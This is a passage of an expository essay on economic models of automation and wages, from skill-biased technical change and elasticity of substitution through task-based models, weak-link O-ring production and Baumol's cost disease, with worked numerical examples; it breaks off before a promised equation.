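Economists also used this kind of model to explain inequality among workers. In the decades after the Second World War, the number of educated workers rose in many countries. This should have lowered their pay, but it rose relative to everyone else's. The standard explanation became skill-biased technical change, in which new technologies such as the computer required skilled users, so demand for graduates grew faster than supply. In 1974, Jan Tinbergen had already described inequality as the outcome of a race between technology and education.

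The formal version replaces capital and labour with two kinds of worker, graduates and everyone else, each with its own productivity term. The graduate premium (how much more graduates earn) then changes as follows:

change in premium = −(1/σ) × growth in relative number of graduates + ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth in their relative productivity

Here σ measures how easily graduates and other workers can replace each other. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4 in 1992. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in the number of graduates relative to other workers lowers the graduate premium by about 7 per cent, and graduates' relative productivity must rise by 25 per cent to offset this. If technology is assumed to follow a steady trend, the equation fits the history of the American graduate premium fairly well.

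It also implies that technology favouring graduates raises everyone else's pay, just as better capital raised the wage. If graduates earn half of all pay, a 1 per cent rise in their productivity raises their own pay by 0.64 per cent and other workers' pay by 0.36 per cent. The growing number of graduates should also have helped less-educated workers by making them scarcer.

In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated men have tended to fall since about 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) point out in *Unpacking Skill Bias* that the model can produce falling pay for unskilled workers only if technology goes backwards. A defender could blame imports or weaker unions, since the model covers only the effect of technology, but this would not explain why the model also requires more productivity growth than occurred. With σ at 1.4, graduates' productivity must rise by 3.5 per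 cent to raise their wage premium by 1 per cent. To match the premium between 1963 and 1987, graduates' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 per cent a year. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain, would then have risen by at least 1.9 per cent a year, but it actually rose by 1.2 per cent.

Even the value of 1.4 is in doubt. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, examined 729 estimates from 76 studies. The average was 1.9, but after they corrected for bias, the evidence for the United States was consistent with 0.6 to 0.9. If σ is below 1, the last term of the equation changes sign, and technology that makes graduates more productive lowers their relative pay. The premium could then have risen only because technology raised the productivity of non-graduates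 more than that of graduates, which is nearly the opposite of what economists meant by skill bias.

One solution is to add capital back as a third input. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes work by Per Krusell and colleagues in which educated workers are strong complements to sophisticated new equipment, while less-educated workers are often substitutes for it. Cheaper equipment then widens the pay gap even if graduates' productivity does not change. But technology need not always favour the educated. In a task-based model by Althoff and Reichardt (2026), AI narrows wage inequality, mainly by simplifying tasks, and raises average wages.

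### No room for displacement

Susskind's main criticism of these models is that they can show technology helping one input or another but cannot show machines taking work away from people. They also don't explain what the help consists of. He quotes David Autor and colleagues, who write that the skill-bias model "fails to answer the question of what it is that computers do". Acemoglu and Restrepo make a similar objection, using a paintbrush as an example. A better brush makes someone a better painter, but a rise in A would make the same person better at driving and bookkeeping too.

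Susskind also claims that technology in the two-skill model cannot make either group worse off in absolute terms. This is correct for a σ of 1.4, because no group's share of income can exceed 1 and so 1 − s/σ stays positive, but it isn't true of the equations in general. If σ is 0.6, the bottom of the corrected range, and graduates earn 70 per cent of all pay, the other workers lose in the same way as the van drivers, because a 1 per cent rise in their productivity lowers their pay by 0.17 per cent.

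The rule that better capital always raises wages assumes a single kind of capital. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate stock alongside ordinary machines and buildings. In that model, better AI raises pay unless AI and labour are very easy to substitute for each other. Past that threshold, better AI acts more like an influx of workers who need the same buildings and equipment. Yango places the threshold well above standard estimates of substitutability, but most of those estimates are for capital as a whole. *AI and jobs* warns that an average across such different kinds of capital reveals little about how easily AI and labour substitute for each other in a firm or an industry.

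So Susskind overstates the point about wages, but I think these exceptions leave his main criticism standing.

 

The drivers lost pay because vans were scarce, so more vans would restore their pay. If the vans drove themselves, adding more would not bring back the drivers' work. But the equation Y = F(BK, AL) can represent a self-driving van only as a better van (a higher B), which must raise drivers' pay, or as a better driver (a higher A).

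Acemoglu and Restrepo list Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, Graetz and Michaels, and William Nordhaus among the economists who modelled automation as making capital more productive, while James Bessen modelled it mostly as making labour more productive.

### Rivals in public debate, helpers in the models

Over the same decades, public debate was mostly about robots replacing workers, which the core models could barely represent. Susskind quotes Autor, who complained in 2015 that journalists and expert commentators exaggerated how far machines substitute for people and ignored the ways machines raise earnings. Susskind also quotes Lawrence Summers, who recalled that when he was an MIT undergraduate in the 1970s, the "stupid people" thought automation would destroy all the jobs, while the "smart people" understood that more output meant more income, and therefore more demand.

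Economists who were optimistic about automation had historical evidence for their view, since pay and employment had grown along with mechanisation for generations. But their models assumed that technology can only help workers. Such models produce optimistic forecasts whether or not optimism is justified, so they would have been little help in predicting a change in that pattern. Economists who relied on them had less reason for confidence than they supposed. This doesn't make the public right, because people who pictured a robot in a worker's place usually left out the cheaper goods and the extra demand for other work, which the economists' models did include.

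### Is a better computer a rise in A or in B?

Jones and Tonetti ask whether a faster computer helps capital or labour, a question that has long puzzled growth economists. A computer that is twice as fast might be like having two of the old ones, which would raise B, or like giving its user more hours in the day, which would raise A. With a capital share of 0.4 and a σ of 0.3, a 1 per cent rise in B raises pay by 1.33 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in A lowers it by 0.33 per cent.

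Much of the literature treats technology as augmenting capital (B) and measures the improvement by how fast the price of computing falls. But Jones and Tonetti's estimates fit badly with that choice. In American private business, B fell by 1.0 per cent a year while labour-augmenting technology (A) grew by 2.3 per cent a year. In software publishing, an industry full of computers, B fell by 1.2 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. Taken literally, these estimates mean that capital became less productive during a period in which the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of about 50 million.

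Income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of value added in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computers are now used almost everywhere. Their price has fallen faster than their use has grown, as one would expect if σ is below 1. But in that case a rise in B raises the labour share, so if better computers are a rise in B, they should have been pushing labour's share up during the years when it fell.

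Jones and Tonetti trace the difficulty to the production function, in which capital and labour are either complements or substitutes, although a computer can be both to labour. A spreadsheet replaces the clerk who added up columns but makes the analyst who reads the totals more valuable. In their task model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital only in the tasks that computers already do.

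## Work as a set of tasks

In task models, firms give each piece of work to whichever input does it most cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) introduce these models in *Tasks at work* with the example of a smartphone. To bring one to market, firms must design it, make the chip, screen and battery, assemble the parts, track stock and advertise the phone. Only people can do some of this work, but for assembly a firm can choose between craft workers, less skilled workers and robots.

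Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, distinguish a task from a skill, which is a worker's stock of abilities for doing tasks. A machine can take over a task without having anything like the skill a person would use. The self-driving van, which the equation Y = F(BK, AL) could not represent, is easy to describe in these terms as capital that does the driving.

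### From Zeira's machines to new tasks

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit David Champernowne with the first model of this kind, in 1961. Joseph Zeira later made it part of a theory of growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which considered inventions that save labour but need more capital. Suppose a machine replaces one worker and costs $12 an hour to own and run. A firm will buy it where workers earn $20 an hour, but not where they earn $5. Productive countries with high wages therefore mechanise first, which makes them more productive still. Zeira used this to explain why gaps in output between countries are so large and last so long.

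Zeira was optimistic about pay. Machines reduce demand for labour in the tasks they take over, but people doing the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so their marginal product rises.

The model, however, does not fit the historical record. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce it to its simplest form, in which capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. The long-run growth rate of output per worker is the rate of general technical progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If general progress is 1 per cent a year and machines go from doing a third of tasks to doing half, growth should rise from 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, and capital's share from a third to a half. Automation continued throughout the twentieth century, but for most of it neither growth nor capital's share showed such a rise.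 Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that the labour share eventually falls to zero in the 1998 model.

Labour economists came to tasks by asking why computers seemed to raise demand for graduates. Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a worker can carry out by following explicit rules, and complement them in non-routine work such as solving problems and communicating. Their model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. According to the paper's abstract, almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same, so data on occupations alone would have missed it.

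In 2011, Acemoglu and David Autor combined the two lines of work. They arranged tasks from simple to complex and gave more skilled workers a comparative advantage in the complex ones. They borrowed this structure from Ricardo's theory of trade, in which countries specialise in the goods they are relatively best at making. In this model, machines can take tasks away from one group of workers and lower its pay outright. Which group loses tasks can also change over time. Restrepo notes that spinning and weaving machines took work from skilled artisans, while robots and office software have mostly taken it from people in the middle of the pay range.

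Acemoglu and Restrepo then addressed the problem of the stable shares. If inventors create new tasks for people as fast as machines take over old ones, machines' share of tasks need not rise. *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) gives the example of the late nineteenth century, when railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dockers, but industry also began to employ new kinds of engineers, machinists, conductors and managers.

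### How firms divide up the tasks

In the parcel-sorting example, a person who earns $30 an hour and sorts 100 parcels in that time costs 30 cents a parcel. A robot that costs $12 an hour and sorts 60 costs 20 cents a parcel, so the employer uses the robot even though it is slower. If the wage fell to $18, a person would cost 18 cents a parcel and the employer would switch back.

More generally, let W be the wage and R the hourly cost of capital. In task i, a person produces γ(i) an hour and a machine produces η(i). A firm uses the machine if

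R/η(i) < W/γ(i)

If we order the tasks by people's relative advantage, γ(i)/η(i), from lowest to highest, machines will do every task below some cut-off and people will do every task above it.

The cut-off can depend on cost or on what is technically possible. In their 2018 model, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that technology is the limit, meaning that a machine would be cheaper than a person in the next task if someone could build it. Automation is then an invention that moves the cut-off to the right. If people are still cheaper in the next task, the same invention changes nothing, because no firm wants to use it.

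Machines can also gradually improve at every task they can do. This too may move the cut-off, but people and machines cost about the same for the tasks that switch from one to the other, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to output. In the 2018 model, the wage rises in this case because machines have improved at the tasks they already did.

When an invention moves the cut-off, it affects pay in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when tasks move to machines. The same number of workers must crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of what one more of them can add. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour because production has become cheaper and output larger. For small changes, in per cent,

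change in wage = (1/σ) × (growth in output − share of labour's tasks lost)

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Unlike better capital in the two-factor model, automation reduces the labour share here whatever the value of σ.

### One gain in output, two different wages

A small economy shows how much depends on this. It has 100 equally important tasks, and σ is 1 (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case), so every task always receives the same share of spending. One unit of capital and one worker are equally good at any task that both can do. If machines do a share β of the tasks, output is

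Y = (K/β)^β × (L/(1 − β))^(1−β)

An example economy has 100 units of capital, 100 workers and 100 tasks, 40 of which machines can do. Each of those 40 tasks gets 2.5 units of capital, and each of the other 60 gets 1.67 workers. Output is 196. Workers receive 60 per cent of it because they do 60 per cent of the tasks, so the wage is 0.6 × 196/100 = 1.18. A unit of capital earns only 0.78, so firms would use machines for more of the work if they could.

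An invention now lets machines do ten more tasks. Each task gets either two units of capital or two workers. Output rises by 2 per cent, to 200, because the economy spreads its resources more evenly across tasks. The labour share falls to 50 per cent, and the wage falls by 15 per cent, to 1.00.

The first of the ten tasks raises output by about 0.4 per cent but takes one task in sixty, or 1.7 per cent, from workers, so the wage falls by about 1.3 per cent. By the tenth task, machines no longer have a cost advantage, so output hardly grows, while workers lose another 2 per cent of their remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for this kind of automation, which is good enough for firms to adopt but not much better than the workers it replaces. It poses the greatest risk to pay. For the wage to stay at 1.18 with a labour share of 50 per cent, output would have to rise by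 a fifth, to 235, and machines would have to be about five times as productive as people in the ten newly automated tasks.

If capital instead becomes about 5 per cent more productive in the 40 tasks it already does, output rises by the same 2 per cent. The labour share stays at 60 per cent, and the wage rises to 1.20.

| | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do 40 tasks | 196 | 60% | 1.18 |
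| Machines take over ten more tasks | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Or: capital improves by 5% in its old 40 tasks | 200 | 60% | 1.20 |
| After the automation, people get ten new tasks | 210 | 60% | 1.26 |

Someone who saw only the output figures could not tell the second row from the third. The labour share would reveal the difference, which makes the choice between the two descriptions partly a matter of evidence. (All the rows hold capital at 100, and with enough additional machines the wage in the second row would recover.)

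The last row shows the effect of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo keep the total number of tasks constant, so each new task replaces an old one that machines were doing. If people are twice as productive in the ten new tasks as people or machines were in the old ones, workers regain their 60 per cent share and earn more than they did at the start.

The example also helps explain the odd finding that American capital has apparently become less productive since 1950. After the automation, the same stock of machines has to cover 50 tasks instead of 40. Aghion and colleagues show that when tasks are gross complements, automation has the same effect on output as a rise in A, the productivity of labour, together with a fall in B, the productivity of capital. If σ were 0.5, the move from 40 to 50 tasks would look like a 44 per cent rise in A and a 36 per cent fall in B. The fall in B that Jones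 and Tonetti estimated may therefore reflect capital being spread over more tasks, rather than computers getting worse.

### When displaced workers look for other tasks

All workers in that economy are alike, so they share the loss. In practice, automation takes tasks from particular workers, who then compete for other workers' tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues call the consequences "ripple effects."

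Their model also differs from the small economy in that firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. With competitive markets and constant returns to scale, this guarantees that automation raises the average wage, because any cost saving has to end up in workers' pay, though which workers gain is an open question.

Suppose five groups of workers each earn a fifth of all income, and σ between tasks is again 1. Machines take over a tenth of one group's tasks and do them for 20 per cent less. If no group can do another's work, the displaced group's pay falls by about 8 per cent and everyone else's rises by a little over 2 per cent. If all five groups can do one another's work equally well, the displaced workers spread across all the groups' tasks, and everyone's pay rises by about half a per cent.

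Most displaced workers can move into some kinds of work but not others. A clerk who loses a job to payroll software can probably move into retail but not into surgery, so shop workers face more competition and surgeons don't. The shop workers may then compete harder for restaurant jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues track these effects with a "propagation matrix", a table that shows, for every pair of groups of workers, how much a fall in demand for one lowers the pay of the other once all the moves have taken place. Automating middle-wage work can therefore lower pay for the lowest-paid workers, even if none of their own tasks are automated.

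A group's real wage falls if and only if automation is concentrated on its tasks, the group cannot easily compete for the work of groups that automation has spared, and the machines save little money. New tasks have the opposite effect, and it spreads to other groups. The people who get the new tasks become more expensive to hire for their old work, so some of that work passes to others.

### Four kinds of technology

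Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology, and only two of them move the boundary between people and machines or create new work:

| Technology | Example | Effect on pay | Effect on the labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people better at some of their present tasks | A better drill | Small, and can be negative for the people who use it | Unclear, usually small |
| Makes capital better at some of its present tasks | More powerful stock-control software | Positive for everyone | Unclear, usually small |
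| Automation | Welding robots | Can be negative for displaced workers | Always negative |
| New tasks for people | Radiology after the invention of X-ray machines | Generally positive for all groups | Positive |

The technology in the first row can lower the pay of the workers it makes more productive, even though it looks the most favourable to workers. Suppose tilers earn a tenth of all income, nobody else can do their work, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. A new tool makes every tiler 10 per cent faster. Builders don't want many more tiled walls unless they also get more wiring, plumbing and plaster, so the price of tiling falls by about 16 per cent. Tilers' pay drops by about 7 per cent, and everyone else's rises by nearly 2 per cent. The tilers are in much the same position as the couriers who had too few vans.

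The same workers would fare better with a technology that made them better at every task. Acemoglu and colleagues struggle to find real examples, but suggest aids for people with poor eyesight. A tiler who sees better also becomes a better electrician and can compete for that work, whereas a tiling tool helps only with tiling. If workers can move into other people's tasks easily enough, this gain outweighs the fall in the price of their old tasks.

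Acemoglu and colleagues warn against calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", and against assuming that a technology which augments workers in some of their tasks will raise their wages. In their model, new tasks raise wages more reliably, because they spread the same hours of labour over more kinds of work without oversupplying any one kind. The effect of better capital also depends on which tasks it improves. Better software for tasks that software already does helps all workers, but capital that improves at everything also competes more strongly with workers in the tasks where they are only slightly cheaper.

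These distinctions matter because the four technologies appear to have had different effects in the United States. Wages there grew at different rates for different groups of workers from 1980 to 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute between 67 and 84 per cent of those differences to automation and new tasks, and at most a few percentage points to technologies that make skilled people better at everything.

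### The routine tasks of 2003

The best-known prediction from this literature, that computers could not do tasks whose rules people cannot state, has held up poorly. Autor, Levy and Murnane based their line between routine and non-routine work on a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." People drive cars and recognise faces without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers cannot write those rules down. Autor, Levy and Murnane's examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

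*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) lists failed predictions about what machines could not do. An early kind of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. In 2013, Autor and co-authors named taking orders and waiting at tables as hard to automate, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying. In 2015, Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that does this came out within months.

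Some of these examples are stronger than others. Susskind notes that the first driverless cars could do very little without help. A tablet can take an order, but somebody still has to carry the plates. Software that reads handwriting or diagnoses disease from images clearly contradicts the prediction.

Autor replied that engineers had found a way round Polanyi's problem. A machine that learns from examples can infer the rules that people follow unknowingly, so these tasks had been more routine than they looked. He also pointed out that Google's car was less adaptable than it seemed, because it relied on detailed maps that people had prepared by hand.

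Susskind thinks this reply misses the more important point that a machine need not follow human rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. A system that identifies skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists drew on 129,450 past cases, more than any doctor could review in a lifetime. If the machine works differently from a doctor, it doesn't matter whether the doctor can explain the diagnosis. Tacit knowledge may even be a sign that a task is vulnerable to automation. Susskind quotes AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that AI can probably take over any mental task that a typical person does with less than a second of thought.

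Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", which describes any task for which somebody can write a routine that a machine can follow, whether or not it resembles the way a human does the task. This avoids the mistake of assuming that machines must work as humans do, but it makes the definition nearly circular. Economists could use the old distinction to identify in advance which jobs to watch, and so discover that it was wrong, but the new one would be hard to disprove.

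The 2003 paper stated that nobody could "at present" describe driving in programmable rules, and it noted in a footnote that a computer can take over a task without reproducing everything a person does. Later writers often treated the limits of 2003 technology as permanent.

The task model still holds without the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks, because Acemoglu and Autor's version and its successors allow machines to take over any kind of task. But the distinction had been reassuring, because it implied that machines would remain unable to do a large amount of work and that computers would make this work more valuable. Without it, optimists need another reason to expect that people will keep enough tasks.

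### Why should new tasks go to people?

In a 2016 essay, Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief's comparison of workers with horses by arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities. They support this with data on job titles. In 2000, about 70 per cent of American software developers held titles that had not existed in earlier classifications. Radiology technician was a new title in 1990, and management analyst was new in 1980. Occupations with a 10 percentage point higher share of new titles at the start of a decade saw employment grow about 5 per cent faster over the next ten years. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that this extra growth accounts for about half of the 17.5 per cent rise in American employment between 1980 and 2007.

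This is good evidence that new work has been important, but weaker evidence that new work naturally suits people, because a job title exists only where somebody has the job. Filtering spam from billions of emails was also a new task, but software did nearly all of it from the start, so it never appeared in a list of occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their model could include new tasks for machines, but they leave these tasks out to save space and because they matter less for explaining the wage changes in the study.

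Acemoglu and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that every group of workers has some tasks which no machine and no other group can do. They state openly that this prevents technology from making any group redundant. The assumption is reasonable for describing the years from 1980 to 2016, but a forecast that relies on it cannot test whether technology will make some workers redundant, which is the question that worries people most.

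Acemoglu and Restrepo offer an economic reason why new tasks might keep up with automation. Rapid automation lowers the cost of labour, which makes it more profitable to invent new work for people and less profitable to automate the next task. The economy eventually returns to its old balance if research on both kinds of invention stays as easy as before, but it settles at a lower labour share if automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks. However, their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) found that over the previous three decades displacement had accelerated in the United States and the creation of new tasks had weakened.

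Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic. They show that unemployment caused by automation should fade to zero if firms adopt every new task and machine, and if the labour share does not fall to zero. Firms buy machines only when wages are high. In this model, wages stay high enough only if new tasks for people arrive faster than machines take over old ones, so automation displaces an ever smaller fraction of workers. The argument is sound, but much of the conclusion comes from assuming that workers will keep a share of income, which Nakamura and Zeira describe as an assumption about the future.

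Economists disagree about how a new task enters production. Nakamura and Zeira add it to the existing tasks and find that firms will adopt it only if tasks are gross substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues treat it as a reorganisation of the whole process, so firms can gain from it even when tasks are gross complements.

### What counts as one task?

Economists can assume a line of tasks in a model, but statisticians have to decide where each task begins and ends, and that choice can greatly change their results. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used expert judgements to rate 702 American occupations and concluded that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk from computers. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later assessed tasks instead, to account for the things people in vulnerable occupations do that computers can't. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives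 their result as 9 to 14 per cent in rich countries. The estimates differ mainly because one study assessed occupations and the other tasks, not because the researchers disagreed about what computers can do.

Tasks can be divided further. For the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a language model splits each task from an official list into two to five subtasks. It rates how far AI could help with each subtask, then labels the whole task according to the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. Labelling tasks this way is sensible, but a shorter subtask can matter more than a longer one, as when a pharmacist takes a minute to check a prescription that an assistant took ten minutes to prepare.

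Jobs are also more than lists of tasks. Nakamura and Zeira treat each job as a single task for simplicity, but concede that a taxi driver also makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car would probably end the job even though it only does the driving. The order of tasks matters too. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes work by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who model production as a sequence of steps. In their model, AI takes over unbroken chains of steps, and firms bundle the rest into new jobs. For example, an insurance clerk might read a claim, check the policy, telephone the customer, calculate the payment and write the letter, and AI might be able to do everything except the call. Because the call comes in the middle, it splits the other four steps into two chains. If it came first, a firm could hand all four to AI together. A score that rates each task separately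 would be the same in both cases.

Defenders of the model can fairly reply that its theory does not require anyone to count tasks. In the model, pay depends on the fraction of a group's work, weighted by its value, that machines take over, and this fraction is the same however finely the work is divided. Estimating it still requires a list of tasks, though, and Restrepo agrees that better measures of automation are among the field's main needs.

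The assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task makes the problem harder. A welding robot replaces a welder completely only if programming and repairing the robot count as separate tasks. Restrepo suggests relaxing the assumption by allowing for machines that need tending, as early spinning machines were tended by women and children, and for customers who prefer to deal with a person. Defining tasks more narrowly also makes perfect substitution more believable, but makes it less believable that firms can assign each task without regard to the ones next to it. The clerk's telephone call is a well-defined task, but what the firm does with it depends on the steps before and after.

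### A race between people and machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo still use the language of a contest. In 2016 they described modern labour markets as a race, with automation "on the side of machines" and new complex tasks "on the side of man". But the competitors are two kinds of invention, and the same company can pay for both. It is debatable whether the task framing replaces the old contest or only moves it.

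Within a single task, people and machines compete more intensely than in Ricardo, because whichever is cheaper does all of the work. Between tasks, they complement each other, like the loaders and the sorting robots in the warehouse. Workers also compete with one another for the tasks that machines don't do, which the simple picture of labour against machinery leaves out.

The old framing of labour versus machines still partly holds in the small economy of 100 tasks. When machines take over ten tasks, the owners of capital gain 21.6, workers lose 17.6, and total output grows by 4. More than four-fifths of the owners' gain comes out of wages, so it is almost accurate to call this a contest. When capital instead gets better at the tasks it already does, output grows by the same amount, but workers gain 2.4 and owners gain 1.6. Ricardo's letter to McCulloch, in which machinery does everything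 that labour does, describes what happens if machines keep taking over tasks until none are left for people.

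## Tasks that depend on one another

Machines that take over some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable, as the sorting robots did for the people who loaded parcels. Economists who think most production works like this use models with weak links, in which the scarcest task limits total output.

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch because record cold had made its O-rings (rubber seals between two parts) brittle enough to leak. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In Kremer's model, a product has value only if every step goes well. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the model multiplies the quality of the steps together, so small differences in care compound.

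Suppose a product is good only if all ten steps in making it go right. If nine of the steps each go right 90 per cent of the time, all nine go right only 39 per cent of the time. A worker who raises the tenth step from 90 per cent to perfect reliability therefore adds about four good products in every hundred. If machines bring the other nine steps up to 99 per cent, the same improvement by the worker adds about nine, so careful work is worth more than twice as much.

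### A machine for one of two tasks

Now take an economy with two tasks. Machines do task 1 and produce M units of it. A hundred workers do task 2 and produce one unit each, so L is 100. Total output is the harmonic mean of the two, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5:

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/L)

If machines produce 100 units, total output is also 100. One more worker would add half a unit, so the competitive wage is 0.50 and workers receive half of everything. Better machines change incomes as follows:

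| Machine output | Total output | Wage | Labour share | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 50 |
| 200 | 133 | 0.89 | 67% | 44 |
| 400 | 160 | 1.28 | 80% | 32 |
| Grows without limit | approaches 200 | approaches 2.00 | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |

Doubling machine output from 100 to 200 raises total output by 33. Workers gain 39, and the machines' owners lose 6. Here the machines only get better at the task they already do. In the economy of 100 tasks, machines moved into ten new tasks, and the owners gained more than the whole increase in output while workers lost.

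The owners keep adding machine output only because they compete with one another. Beyond 100 units, each increase lowers their combined income, so a single company that owned every machine would stop there, and the wage would stay at 0.50. The workers' gains also depend on machines being unable to do task 2. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the total wage bill rises in the early stages of automation, then reaches a ceiling and falls.

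### Baumol's cost disease

The American economist William Baumol described a drawback of this in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Factories have become far more productive and pay higher wages, so orchestras also have to pay more to keep musicians from taking other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

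It also slows growth. Suppose machine output in the two-task economy grows by 5 per cent a year and the workers never improve. Total output then grows by 5 per cent times the machines' share of income, which shrinks as machine output rises. Growth is 2.5 per cent a year when machine output is 100, 1 per cent when it is 400, and less than half a per cent when it is 1,000.

### Why so many jobs remain

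In a 2015 essay, "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?", David Autor used complementary tasks to explain why two centuries of automation had not left most people out of work. Most jobs need several kinds of input, such as effort, judgement and technical skill, and a machine that supplies one of them makes the others more valuable. Autor argued that workers gain if they do the tasks that machines leave, but gain less if many other people can move into the same work. Employment also depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall.

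The standard example is the bank teller. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Dutt recounts in *How to AI?* that total teller employment rose for about a quarter of a century. Smartphones then brought mobile banking, which removed much of the reason for having branches and eroded the network. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, and the remaining tasks were valuable only in a branch.

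The number of people who can do the remaining work depends on which tasks the machine takes over. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes research by Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left mostly with solving problems and dealing with clients. Fewer people qualify for that job, so pay can rise while employment falls. If a machine instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while pay falls.

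### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans notes that lawyers who no longer review documents might give better advice and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) worked out when the first outcome is possible. They applied Kremer's multiplication to a worker who has a fixed number of hours to divide among essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

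In a hypothetical job, for example, a worker has eight hours to do four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. Machines can do any of the tasks at quality 2, the same quality the worker achieves by spending two hours on each.

| Tasks done by machines | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
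| 1 | 2.67 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | none | 16 |

Automating one task raises output as long as the machine's quality is above 0.84, which is less than half the quality the worker achieved. But replacing the worker in the fourth task brings output back down to 16, because no one now spends eight hours on that task.

Firms may also automate several tasks at once rather than one by one. Suppose each unit of output sells for a dollar and each machine costs $23 to rent. One machine leaves the firm with $14.90 before wages, less than the $16 it had with none. Two machines leave it with $18. The firm should rent both or neither, and a slight fall in the rental price could take it from no automation to automating half the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI exposure scores, which add up the tasks AI can do, will overstate how many people AI displaces when tasks are complements.

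The size of the gain in this example depends on the generous assumption that four times as many hours produce four times the quality. A radiologist who spends four times as long on a scan is unlikely to be four times as accurate, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

Automating the first few of a group of related tasks may have little or no effect on output. *Workflows and Automation* reaches this result for jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. A lawyer who has read the documents, for instance, may argue the case better. Workers in such jobs keep doing some tasks that machines could do, and automating the rest of the group has a larger effect than automating the first few. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) likewise finds that the returns arrive only once AI is good enough to handle longer runs of neighbouring steps. If either is right, disappointing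 results from early AI tools are weak evidence about how later ones will perform.

Whether higher productivity brings more jobs depends on demand, as it did for the parcel loaders, and on how many tasks the job contains. Imas supposes that automating a task costs a firm $10 million. The firm still needs the worker if nineteen other tasks remain, but if it automates the last one it saves the whole wage, so it has a much stronger reason to pay. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, even though AI can help with far more of a consultant's tasks. Gans cautions that as a machine that could do the entire job becomes credible, the worker may have less power to bargain over pay, even while being more productive than ever. How many valuable tasks people keep also depends on what kinds of tools companies choose to build.

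In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. He attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans, and expects pay to fall in jobs where AI can do everything, such as driving for Uber. Other causes, such as growing demand for scans, could also have raised radiologists' pay, so we can't tell from this case alone how much complementary tasks helped them.

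### How much growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure weak links across the American economy. They treated capital's apparent loss of productivity as a sign that machines were spreading to more tasks. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and worked out how fast machines and people had improved at the tasks themselves.

When automation is gradual, the benefit comes after the switch, because the machine keeps getting better faster than a person would. This gives their central equation:

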